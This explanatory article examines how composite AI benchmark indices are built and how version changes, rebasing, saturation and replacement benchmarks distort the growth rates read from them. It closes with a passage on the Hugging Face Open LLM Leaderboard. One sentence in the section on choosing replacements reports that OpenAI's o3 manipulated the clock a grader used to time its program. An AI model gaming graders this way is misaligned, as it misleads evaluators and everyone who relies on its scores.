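# How version changes, rebasing and saturation affect measured growth in AI capability

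## How composite AI indices are built and how a growth rate is read from them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, programming problems or business reports written from a folder of documents. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Because each benchmark covers only part of what language models do, several organisations publish a composite index, a single number computed from a model's results on several benchmarks, which are called the index's components. Readers treat these indices as a record of progress and calculate a yearly growth rate from them. That rate depends on how fast the models improve, but also on which components the index contains, how hard they are and how the index's maintainers set the scale.

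### Three ways of combining scores

The simplest composite index is a weighted average. If $s_b$ is a model's score on component $b$, and $w_b$ is the weight of that component, with all weights adding up to 1, then

$$I = \sum_b w_b \, s_b$$

The testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 5.0.1, covers nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category has a quarter of the weight. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model designs, lists the category values for one model, Mistral Large 4, under version 5.0: 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0. In a weighted average, a 10-point gain on a component with a weight of 15 percent raises a model's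 index by only 1.5 points.

A second method uses pairwise comparisons. Judges pick the better of two models' answers to the same task, and a statistical procedure turns the wins and losses into ratings, much like the Elo ratings of chess players. GDPval-AA v2.1, a current test of office work with 220 tasks, uses this method. Artificial Analysis has a panel of AI judges compare the outputs and fixes the rating of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. This model is the anchor, and its rating is a convention that sets the scale for all the others.

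The third method is a fitted capability scale. A statistical model uses all available scores at once to place both AI models and benchmarks on the same scale. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks this way in its Epoch Capabilities Index, as its *Overview* describes.

A single index can also mix methods. One component of the Intelligence Index, the knowledge-work test AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2000. The best rating at the launch of version 5 was 1812, which converts to 0.656. The component has a weight of 15 percent, so this score adds 9.8 points to the index. If the firm had subtracted 700 instead, the same rating would have added 8.3 points.

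### The frontier series and its yearly rate

Growth rates are usually calculated from the frontier series, which is the highest index score that any model has reached up to each date. The series rises when a new model sets a record and otherwise stays flat. It can fall only if the index changes version or existing scores are revised. Weak releases do not affect the series, but the growth rate then depends entirely on a handful of record-setting models.

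An analyst can read a rate from the series in two ways. One is to subtract the start from the end and divide by the time between them:

$$g = \frac{F(t_1) - F(t_0)}{t_1 - t_0}$$

Here $F(t)$ is the frontier score at time $t$, and $g$ is measured in points per year. The other method is to fit a straight line through all the models that held the record at release and take its slope. Epoch AI has published the dated scores behind its own fitted line, so both methods can be applied to the same data, as they stood on 1 September 2026. The first record in this period is OpenAI's o1-mini (12 September 2024, 136.64 points), and the last is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026, 162.48 points).

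| How the rate is read | Points per year |
|---|---|
| End minus start, o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | 14.9 |
| End minus start, beginning three months later with OpenAI's o1 | 13.4 |
| End minus start, from o1-mini up to 1 September 2026, with no new record after June | 13.1 |
| Line fitted through all 13 record-setting models | 14 |

The estimates differ by almost two points a year only because they are calculated differently. o1-mini lies a little below the fitted line and Claude Fable 5 a little above it, so calculating the rate from these two models gives a higher figure than the line does. The fitted line is safer because no single model determines it, but it is still uncertain because the scores are. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the gain over several months.

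### Why points and not percentages

Expressing such a rate as percentage growth means very little on most of these scales, because a percentage compares a gain with the score's distance from zero, and the scale's designers chose where to put zero.

The Epoch scale has two versions, which show how the choice of zero affects percentage growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original. Adding a constant to all capabilities and difficulties, or stretching the whole scale, would fit the data equally well, so the paper sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, one of its benchmarks, and uses the same benchmark to fix the unit. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a rise of 66 percent. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores 126.19 on that index, so the rise to GPT-5 is 19 percent.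 The two fits do not use identical data or methods, but almost the entire gap between 66 and 19 percent comes from the position of the zero.

Points per year avoid this problem, though they still depend on the unit. Ho and colleagues measured frontier growth of 0.55 units a year (with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67), and the public index shows 14 points a year for recent models. These two figures cannot be compared to tell which period was faster. The ratio of two gains on the same scale, however, stays the same when the zero and unit change. Epoch AI's *FAQ* likewise states that the absolute slope has no meaning, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch AI reports 14 points a year for the frontier of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and 6 for the models without such training. The ratio of about 2.3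 does not depend on the choice of anchors, though it may still depend on the benchmarks.

Percentage growth in a weighted average also depends on where zero is set, and a score of zero does not necessarily mean no capability. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25 percent of them right without any knowledge, and the zero of AA-Briefcase is an Elo rating of 500. The difficulty of the tasks also affects the growth rate. If the leading model rises from 50 to 55, its score grows by 10 percent. If the maintainers had included harder tasks from the start, and both scores had been 20 points lower, the same 5-point rise would be growth of 17 percent.

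### How an index wears out and how it breaks

Every benchmark has a ceiling and a floor, the highest and lowest scores a model can get in practice. The ceiling is often below 100 percent because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. The floor is zero, or the guessing rate where guessing is possible. Headroom is the distance from the best current score to the ceiling. If 6 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, the ceiling is about 94, so a best score of 90 leaves about 4 points of headroom rather than 10.

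A benchmark is saturated when it has no useful headroom. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only when the top models' scores are near the ceiling and so close together that the differences could be noise. It uses "stagnation" for top scores that cluster well below the ceiling, which a new kind of model may end. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard to apply because reliable estimates of the noise and the ceiling are rare. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks, based on their measure of how tightly the top scores cluster.

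A version break is a date on which an index changes its components, weights, scale or grading, so scores from before and after are not directly comparable. When the Intelligence Index moved to version 4.0 in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, as VentureBeat reported, even though no model had become worse.

Rebasing is a narrower change, in which the maintainers reset a scale's zero, unit or reference model while the models being measured stay the same. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the GDPval-AA ratings so that human performance stood at 1000. In September it adopted the present anchor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Rebasing alone is harmless, because anyone who knows the rule can convert the old numbers into new ones, but it usually comes with other changes. In the June reset, Artificial Analysis also introduced new judges and raised the limit on the number of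 steps a model could take from 100 to 250, and no conversion rule can correct for those changes.

### Too slow, too fast, or no series at all

These mechanisms can distort a growth rate downwards or upwards, and they can also leave the analyst without a series to measure.

Growth looks too slow when saturated benchmarks keep their weight in the index. For example, an index of four equally weighted benchmarks rises 8 points a year if the best models gain 8 points a year on each. Once two of the benchmarks reach their ceilings, the index rises only 4 points a year, even if models keep gaining 8 points a year on the other two.

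The opposite error can occur when maintainers replace a saturated component with one on which models are improving quickly. The index would then appear to accelerate even if the models kept improving at the same pace. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the leading models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, rose by 30 percentage points within one year. This benchmark had a weight of 12 percent in the Intelligence Index in June 2026. At that weight, a gain of 30 points a year adds 3.6 points a year to the total, while a saturated component would add nothing.

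Corrections to grading can have a similar effect. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis raised the time limit in the grader of SciCode, a scientific programming test, from 60 to 300 seconds, because slow but correct programs had counted as failures. The firm also regraded its earlier results. Otherwise, part of the difference in scores between older and newer models would have come from the longer time limit.

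Sometimes the old models have no score on the new version, so there is no growth measurement to distort. Raschka's gallery had 110 entries on 2 November 2026, six days after the launch of version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis had pages for 87 of them, and 15 had a total under the new version. Raschka correctly lists the others as not available, even where an older score exists, and keeps old and new scores in separate fields. Most of these models therefore have no score in the new series to follow their old ones. More scores may have been added since, but each rerun costs money.

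### Why maintainers change an index at all

Publishers revise an index, even though this breaks comparison with earlier scores, because a fixed index eventually stops distinguishing between models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 in September 2026, it said it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" during a run of major model launches. It went ahead with the update because the frontier was moving so quickly, and dropped the science test GPQA Diamond as saturated. Versions 4.3 and 5.0 followed by the end of October. With version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) also launched a separate Progress Index, meant to track capability over time on one continuous scale, so it now has one index for ranking current models and another for measuring growth.

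*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which predates the present indices, combined nine existing language-understanding tasks and used a single average as its headline figure. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the best average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by 24 May 2019. Nangia and Bowman also paid non-experts to do the same tasks after brief instruction, and these people averaged 87.1. By early July, the best system averaged 88.4.

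In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress and offered a successor. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and chose the rest from an open call, discarding proposals that were too easy for a system built on BERT, a leading language model of the time. They weighted the eight tasks equally because they lacked a fair criterion for weighting them differently. The new benchmark started with room for scores to rise because they had selected tasks for difficulty, so its early scores reflect that selection as much as the state of the technology.

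It is less clear whether GLUE was saturated in the strict sense. Its makers took human performance as the mark to beat, and the best system had passed it. Akhtar and colleagues reject this criterion because a benchmark may still separate models that all outperform the human sample. GLUE's ceiling was evidently above the human score of 87.1. But because the new version was named SuperGLUE, readers could tell that the two sets of scores didn't belong on one line. Current indices keep their name and change a version number, which is easier to overlook on a chart.

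Statistical offices face a related problem with consumer prices. They set the price level of a base year to 100, and from time to time they move the base year and update the basket of goods. Moving the base year doesn't change percentage growth. If an index goes from 120 to 126, prices have risen by 5 percent, and if the office resets the 120 to 100, the same rise runs from 100 to 105. The gain in points changes, but the percentage stays the same because prices have a true zero. On a fitted capability scale, shifting the zero changes percentage growth but leaves gains in points unchanged. Changing the contents of an index is harder to handle than rebasing it, for both prices and AI. A statistical office can collect the prices of both baskets in the same month and join the two series there. The maintainers of an AI index can do the same only if they run some of the same models on both versions.

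## How saturated and newly added benchmarks change the slope of an average

An average of benchmark scores can start rising faster or level off while models improve at a steady pace, because each benchmark's score responds unevenly to capability. The score barely moves while the tasks are too hard for every model, climbs quickly once models begin to solve them, and barely moves again when only a few remain unsolved.

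### The curve of a single benchmark

The usual description of this response is the logistic curve. If $C$ is a model's capability and $D$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, both on the same scale, the model's score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The factor $a$ is the benchmark's discrimination, which determines how sharply the score rises around that point. Epoch AI uses this formula in its Capabilities Index and relates $a$ to how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, once models can solve one, they soon solve most of the others, so the curve is steep. A wider spread of difficulties makes the curve flatter.

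Epoch AI's scores for three mathematics benchmarks, covering models released up to September 2025, show how one benchmark takes over from another. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong American high-school students, and FrontierMath includes problems up to research level.

| Model | Capability (Epoch index) | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
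|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 11% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.1 | – | 6% | 0% |
| o1-mini (high) | 136.8 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on GSM8K but only 1 percent on Mock AIME. From GPT-4o to o1-mini, the capability estimate rose by 7.7 points and the Mock AIME score by 41, or 5.3 points for each point of capability. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the Mock AIME score rose by only 3.4 points for each point of capability, and by then FrontierMath scores had begun to rise. These numbers illustrate the curve but can't be used to test it, because Epoch AI assumed the same curve when estimating capability.

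The growth rate of an average follows directly. The derivative of the logistic curve with respect to $C$ is $a\,s(1-s)$. If capability grows at a constant rate $g$, an index with weights $w_b$ therefore grows at

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = g \sum_b w_b \, a_b \, s_b (1 - s_b)$$

Only $g$ describes the pace of the models. Everything after the summation sign depends on which benchmarks the index contains and how well the models score on them. The product $s(1-s)$ is 0.25 at a score of 50 percent, 0.09 at 10 or 90 percent, and about 0.01 at 1 or 99 percent. A component at 5 or 95 percent adds about a fifth as much to the slope as it does at 50 percent.

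A benchmark scored from 0 to 100 can add a total of 100 points, multiplied by its weight, to an average. Its score takes $4.4/(a\,g)$ years to climb from 10 to 90 percent, so doubling its discrimination, $a$, doubles the rate of growth and halves the duration. An average grows evenly only if the difficulties of its components are spread out so that one starts to climb as another levels off.

### A worked example with invented numbers

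Suppose an index consists of two equally weighted benchmarks, A and B, both with discrimination 1. A has difficulty 0 and B has difficulty 4. The best model's capability starts at 0 and rises by 1 a year. In year 3, when the best model scores 95 percent on A, the maintainers replace A with a benchmark of difficulty 6.

| Year | A | B | Replacement | Index with A | Index with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
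| 0 | 50.0 | 1.8 | – | 25.9 | – |
| 1 | 73.1 | 4.7 | – | 38.9 | – |
| 2 | 88.1 | 11.9 | – | 50.0 | – |
| 3 | 95.3 | 26.9 | 4.7 | 61.1 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 50.0 | 11.9 | 74.1 | 31.0 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 86.2 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 93.9 | 69.0 |
| 7 | 99.9 | 95.3 | 73.1 | 97.6 | 84.2 |

Benchmark A gains 23, 15, 7, 3 and 1 points in successive years. Anyone who followed A alone would conclude that progress had nearly stopped by year 5. The index still gains between 11 and 13 points a year up to year 5, because B starts to climb as A levels off. If the maintainers did not change the index, it would gain 8 points and 4 points in the next two years.

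The replacement lowers the published index from 61 to 16 in year 3. The index gains 15 and 19 points in the next two years, where the old version would have gained 13 and 12. A reader who knows about the version break will ignore the fall, but may well mistake the rise in the annual gain from 11 points before the break to 19 after it for faster AI progress. Shifting the new series up by 45 points closes the gap at the break but doesn't remove the false acceleration.

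The same arithmetic can hide a real slowdown. If capability growth halved in year 3, the new version would gain 7, 8, 9 and 10 points over the next four years. On a chart, this would look like a dip followed by a recovery, even though capability would be growing at half its former rate throughout.

### Ceilings and floors

Few benchmarks run from 0 to 100 in practice. With a floor $f$ and a ceiling $c$, the curve becomes

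$$s = f + (c - f)\,p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

and the growth of the component shrinks by the factor $c - f$. A four-option test with a floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 95 has 70 points to give, and it grows fastest at 60 percent, halfway between the two.

Faulty questions put a ceiling on benchmark scores. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as an automatic grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Some wrong keys follow a pattern, such as treating depreciation or percentage growth as linear. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), benchmark labels rarely change after release, and later benchmarks copy them, errors included. Two components of an index may therefore share faulty questions and reach their ceilings for the same reason.

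GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, has little room left to raise an index. The website LabIndex reports an Epoch AI estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the questions are invalid, which puts the ceiling at about 95 percent. It also lists a best score of 94.3 percent and a weight of 6 percent in version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. From that score, GPQA Diamond could add at most 0.34 points to the index if every question were valid, and at most 0.04 points with a ceiling of 95 percent.

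The leading scores have since reached the estimated ceiling. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists the top three models at 95.45, 95.20 and 94.70 percent on 1 September 2026, a gap of about one and a half questions between first and third. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. For the best score to be this high, either the share of invalid questions must be at the low end of the estimate, or models can find the expected answer to some of the invalid questions.

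Estimates of faulty questions are much higher for Humanity's Last Exam. The blogger Gabor recounts in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with the help of subject experts and several AI models. They accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and couldn't settle the validity of the remaining 689.

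Subtracting the percentage of faulty questions from 100 would put the ceiling too low, because a fault doesn't always stop a model from giving the expected answer. The faults that Zhai and colleagues repaired include, for example, errors in the worked solutions and in notation. Models scored between 8 and 20 percent on the repaired questions in their original form, and between 43 and 52 percent after the repair.

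SWE-Bench Pro, an even clearer case, asks models to change real software projects and marks the results with automatic tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review assisted by AI agents found 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, and a separate panel of software engineers found 34.1 percent broken. Subtracting the broken tasks gives a maximum score of about 73 or 66 percent, but the best model had already reached 80.3 percent.

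This is partly because some broken tests are too lenient and let incomplete solutions pass. The agent-assisted review found that lenient tests were the main fault in 4.1 percent of the tasks, while the engineers put the share at 9.4 percent. Adding these tasks back raises the ceiling to only 77 or 75 percent. The best model must therefore have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or misleading instructions, perhaps because it guessed what the tests demanded or had seen the code in training. Once a score exceeds the true share of sound tasks, further gains measure something other than the skill the benchmark's makers meant to test.

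A benchmark's floor also hides differences between models. On Mock AIME, where guesses are almost never right, Epoch AI lists both Llama 3-8B and GPT-4 at 1 percent, although their capability estimates are 9 points apart. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, and some leaderboards rescale their scores so that guessing counts as zero. Rescaling removes the offset but can't recover differences between models that were all guessing.

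### Error rates, odds and logits

Several transformations promise to undo the flattening near the top. The simplest is to track the error rate, $1-s$, and ask how quickly it falls. Another is to use the odds, $s/(1-s)$, which is the number of correct answers for each wrong one. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and on the logistic curve it equals $a(C-D)$. It therefore rises by the same amount for every unit of capability. Applied to benchmark A from the example, the measures look like this:

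| Year | Score | Error rate | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 7.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 20.1 | 3 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 54.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 148.4 | 5 |

The error rate measures progress well near the top of the scale, where it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 a year, but poorly near the bottom, where it hardly changes when a score rises from 1 to 3 percent correct. The odds grow by a factor of 2.7 every year, which makes steady progress look exponential, and only the logit shows it as a straight line.

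All of this depends on knowing the benchmark's ceiling, because an analyst has to assume a ceiling $c$ to compute the logit of a score $s$ as $\ln\big(s/(c-s)\big)$. Suppose the true ceiling is 95 percent and the best score rises from 90 to 94. The table compares this rise with one from 40 to 50 percent on the same benchmark.

| Assumed ceiling | Logit gain from 40% to 50% | Logit gain from 90% to 94% |
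|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 96% | 0.42 | 1.14 |
| 95% (true) | 0.42 | 1.65 |
| 94.5% | 0.43 | 2.24 |

The assumed ceiling has almost no effect on the measured gain when scores are in the middle of the range. Near the top, a one-point error in the ceiling cuts the measured gain by almost a third, and ignoring the ceiling altogether cuts it by two thirds. If the assumed ceiling is too low, the measured gain grows without limit as the score approaches it. The formula is undefined for scores above the ceiling, as with GPQA Diamond, where the assumed ceiling is 95 and the best score is 95.45.

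The transformations also magnify noise. With 198 questions, the standard error from sampling alone is 3.6 points at a score of 50 percent and 1.5 points at 95 percent. On the logit scale, these errors become 0.14 and 0.33. Stretching the top of the scale restores the slope, but it can't add information that the last few questions don't contain.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, which is that other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data as well as the logistic does. The choice of curve determines which gains count as equal. Under the logistic, a rise from 27 to 50 percent equals one from 88 to 95, but under a different curve it wouldn't. Changing the curve doesn't change the order of the models, so the objection matters little for a ranking. It matters more for a growth rate, because the claim that progress has sped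 up or slowed down compares gains made in different parts of the curve.

### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues have made the most systematic study so far of how often the leading models become indistinguishable on a benchmark. They count a benchmark as saturated only if the top scores are statistically alike and close to the ceiling.

Their index compares the spread of the five best scores with the expected noise. For a test with $n$ questions they estimate the standard error of a score as

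$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

and then calculate

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{SE(s_1)^2 + SE(s_5)^2}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

where $s_1$ is the best score and $s_5$ the fifth best. If the top five are level, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five ran from 98.2 to 99.2 percent, which gives $R = 0.30$ and $S = 0.92$. On Humanity's Last Exam they were 11.4 points apart, and $S$ was 0.22. Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation and values of 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 29 benchmarks above the lower threshold, 14 were also above the higher one.

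The index measures only the first of the two conditions, because the researchers had no independent estimates of the ceilings and used the best observed score instead. LiveBench, a test whose questions change regularly, has an index value of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks therefore include both tests with little room left for improvement and tests on which the current models happen to score about the same.

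The count also depends on the square root of $n$ in the formula. The researchers use it to keep a few very large test sets from dominating the comparison, but it makes the 500 problems of MATH-500 count as 22. With the full 500, the same scores would give $S = 0.14$, which is in their "low" category. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the ranking stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the headline figure of nearly half.

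Benchmark age and test-set size were most consistently associated with saturation in a joint regression. On its own, age had a modest association that was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those older than five years. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because a larger test-set size $n$ reduces the noise estimate in the formula and therefore lowers the saturation measure $S$.

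The study found that private test sets gave no detectable protection against saturation, and it recommends that benchmark makers not rely on secrecy alone. The evidence for this is thin because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. The comparison of 28 closed-answer with 31 open-answer benchmarks, which also showed no meaningful difference, has stronger evidence behind it. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation somewhat better than others of similar age.

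The study is also limited because it takes a single snapshot of public leaderboards, some of which lack the newest models, and doesn't follow any benchmark over time. It includes only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, so it may miss old, abandoned tests. That would make the effect of age look smaller than it is.

The distinction between saturation and stagnation matters more for a growth rate than the count does. By the slope formula, a benchmark stagnated at 79 percent can still grow at two thirds of its maximum rate once a better model arrives, while one saturated at 99 percent can grow at only 4 percent of its maximum rate. A maintainer who drops a stagnated benchmark therefore removes growth that the index would have recorded later.

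### Choosing replacements with headroom

Maintainers who replace a benchmark in an average tend to look for one on which current models do badly. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a benchmark is already useless if the best model scores 80 percent at launch, and that the best score should start between 0.1 and 10 percent. The paper also cites Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, who suggests tasks so hard that models would still score zero even after a threefold improvement.

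This is sensible advice for anyone who wants a test to last, but it places every new component at the bottom of its curve. With discrimination 1 and capability growth of 1 unit a year, a benchmark that starts at 10 percent gains 13, 22 and 24 points in its first three years. Progress appears to accelerate even though the models improve at a constant rate. A benchmark that starts at 0.1 percent stays below 6 percent for four years, then gains 8, 16 and 24 points in the next three. During those first four years it adds almost nothing to the index's growth, just like a saturated benchmark. If maintainers replace several components at once, these curves coincide, and the whole index rises slowly and then steeply.

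The slope also depends on the new component's discrimination. If the replacement in the worked example had discrimination 2 instead of 1, because its tasks were more uniform in difficulty, the index would gain 27 points between years 5 and 6 rather than 19. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes this dependence. Benchmark makers tune their tests to tell current and near-future models apart, so the steepness of a series partly reflects how they choose tasks. A real slowdown could go unnoticed if new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of difficulty.

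Headroom may also require new kinds of tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that it no longer works to build benchmarks from short text problems that are easy to grade and on which human experts still beat the models. New tests have to give up at least one of these features. They might use images or much longer tasks, accept answers that are hard to grade, or go beyond what experts can do. In one informal trial, Epoch AI's staff gave leading models the manual for a piece of IKEA furniture and a picture of the labelled parts, and asked them to find the step in which each part first appears. The best model scored around 40 percent.

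A component of this kind brings its own rate of progress into the index. The single $g$ in the slope formula then becomes a separate $g_b$ for each component:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \sum_b w_b \, g_b \, a_b \, s_b (1 - s_b)$$

Adding a benchmark in an area where models are weak could make an index grow faster or slower. If progress there has been slow for a deep reason, the new component will hold down the index's growth for years. If developers had paid the area little attention, they can catch up quickly once it counts toward a prominent index.

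Developers have good reasons to train towards a benchmark that customers and journalists watch, and this training raises $g_b$ for that component. Some of the gain may be real skill that carries over to other work, and some may come from familiarity with the format or exploitation of the scoring. Gabor recalls that the testing organisation METR found OpenAI's o3 model manipulating the clock that the grader used to measure how fast its program ran. Akhtar and colleagues' data show an association between a benchmark's age and its saturation. This could be because developers optimise for fixed tests or because older benchmarks have faced more generations of better models, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

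### How quickly new benchmarks fill up

Epoch AI says benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate. GPQA is towards the upper end of that range. GPT-4 scored 38.8 percent on it when it appeared in November 2023, and by May 2026 Epoch AI described it as clearly saturated, after what it called "remarkable staying power".

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) collected reported scores on 52 reasoning benchmarks and found that at least one model family had passed 80 percent on 27 of them. Of the remaining 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. The fixed 80 percent threshold does not account for benchmarks' ceilings, and models had had little time to improve on the newest benchmarks. Still, only two benchmarks from before 2023 remained below the threshold, so few in the sample had stayed below it for long.

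Robotics shows a similar pattern. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best control program is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90 percent of the tasks. This standard is looser than a score near the ceiling, so benchmarks reach it sooner. The sets of tasks that were hard at release took 7 to 21 months to reach it. On the newest benchmark, RoboDojo, the share of tasks on which the best program succeeds at least half the time rose from 11 to 44 percent in four months.

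Benchmark scores don't always climb gradually. On GraphWalks, a test of how well models keep track of information in very long texts, Epoch AI notes that Claude Mythos reached 80 percent when no earlier model had reached 40. If one new model jumps like this on several components of an index, the index rises sharply and then abruptly loses most of its slope, even if the components nominally differ in difficulty.

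SWE-Bench Pro went through almost the whole life cycle of a benchmark within a year. Developers turned to it because its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, was saturated and flawed. In an earlier audit, OpenAI had found material flaws in 59.4 percent of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. The Center for AI Safety added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard because earlier benchmarks were approaching their ceilings, according to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In an index that gave SWE-Bench Pro a weight of 10 percent, this rise alone would have added 5.7 points. OpenAI then found about 30 percent of the tasks broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

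## The Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard and its 2024 change of benchmarks

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, ran its Open LLM Leaderboard from 2023 until March 2025. On a single day in June 2024, it replaced every benchmark, rescaled the scores and updated the testing software. The highest average score on the leaderboard fell from 81.3 to 43.0. The results of both versions are still public and can be used to estimate how much of the fall came from harder tests and how much from the rescaling.

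### A shared test for open models

The idea for the leaderboard came from a team at Hugging Face that wanted to reproduce the published results of several models. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, this was nearly impossible because developers reported scores without the code behind them and often chose prompts that suited their own model. The team decided to run the models itself, with the same questions in the same order. Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*, an interview with the lead maintainer Clémentine Fourrier, dates the launch to summer 2023.

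The maintainers ran the tests with one fixed version of the Evaluation Harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI, so models tested months apart went through the same code. The scores could still differ from those reported elsewhere. In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA, then the top model, scored much lower on the knowledge test MMLU than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigated the gap.

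At that point the leaderboard showed four benchmarks. The final table of the first version has six, so the benchmarks in the average had already changed once without a new version number. However, the table gives all six scores for models dated as early as September 2023. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds about 7,260 rows of these results, last updated on 25 June 2024.

### Why the maintainers changed the benchmarks

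Hugging Face announced version 2 the next day and gave three reasons. The first was saturation, as models had reached the human baseline on MMLU, ARC's science questions and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The same criterion had been applied to GLUE.

The second reason was contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test questions or on very similar material. Some instruction-training datasets included material from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. High scores on these two benchmarks were therefore no longer reliable evidence of good arithmetic or accurate answers.

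The third problem was errors. Several research groups had found mistakes in MMLU's answers. On GSM8K, the leaderboard's own software treated a colon as the end of an answer, so a model that wrote "Let's work through this:" lost everything after the colon. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 0 on GSM8K for this reason and later did well on harder mathematics. A model that should have scored 90 percent on GSM8K but got 0 lost 15 points from its six-benchmark average.

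Saturation lowers the measured growth rate, and contamination raises it. The colon fault lowered the scores of verbose models, so if newer models were more verbose, it hid some of their progress. Pinning the software made the fault consistent, but it can still distort the growth rate when the models' style of answering changes.

The table compares the two sets of benchmarks. The best scores come from the final tables of the leaderboard's first and second versions, both on Hugging Face. The best scores in different rows may belong to different models.

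| Benchmark | What it tests | Score from guessing | Best raw score | Best rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1 (to June 2024)** | | | | |
| ARC | School science | 25% | 87.5 | – |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 25% | 92.8 | – |
| MMLU | Knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 89.4 | – |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | No single rate | 82.3 | – |
| Winogrande | What a word in a sentence refers to | 50% | 91.5 | – |
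| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 0% | 88.2 | – |
| **Version 2 (June 2024 to March 2025)** | | | | |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder, cleaned-up MMLU | about 10% | 73 | 70.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 25% | 47 | 29.4 |
| MuSR | Long puzzles, such as murder mysteries | 20–50% by task type | 60 | 38.7 |
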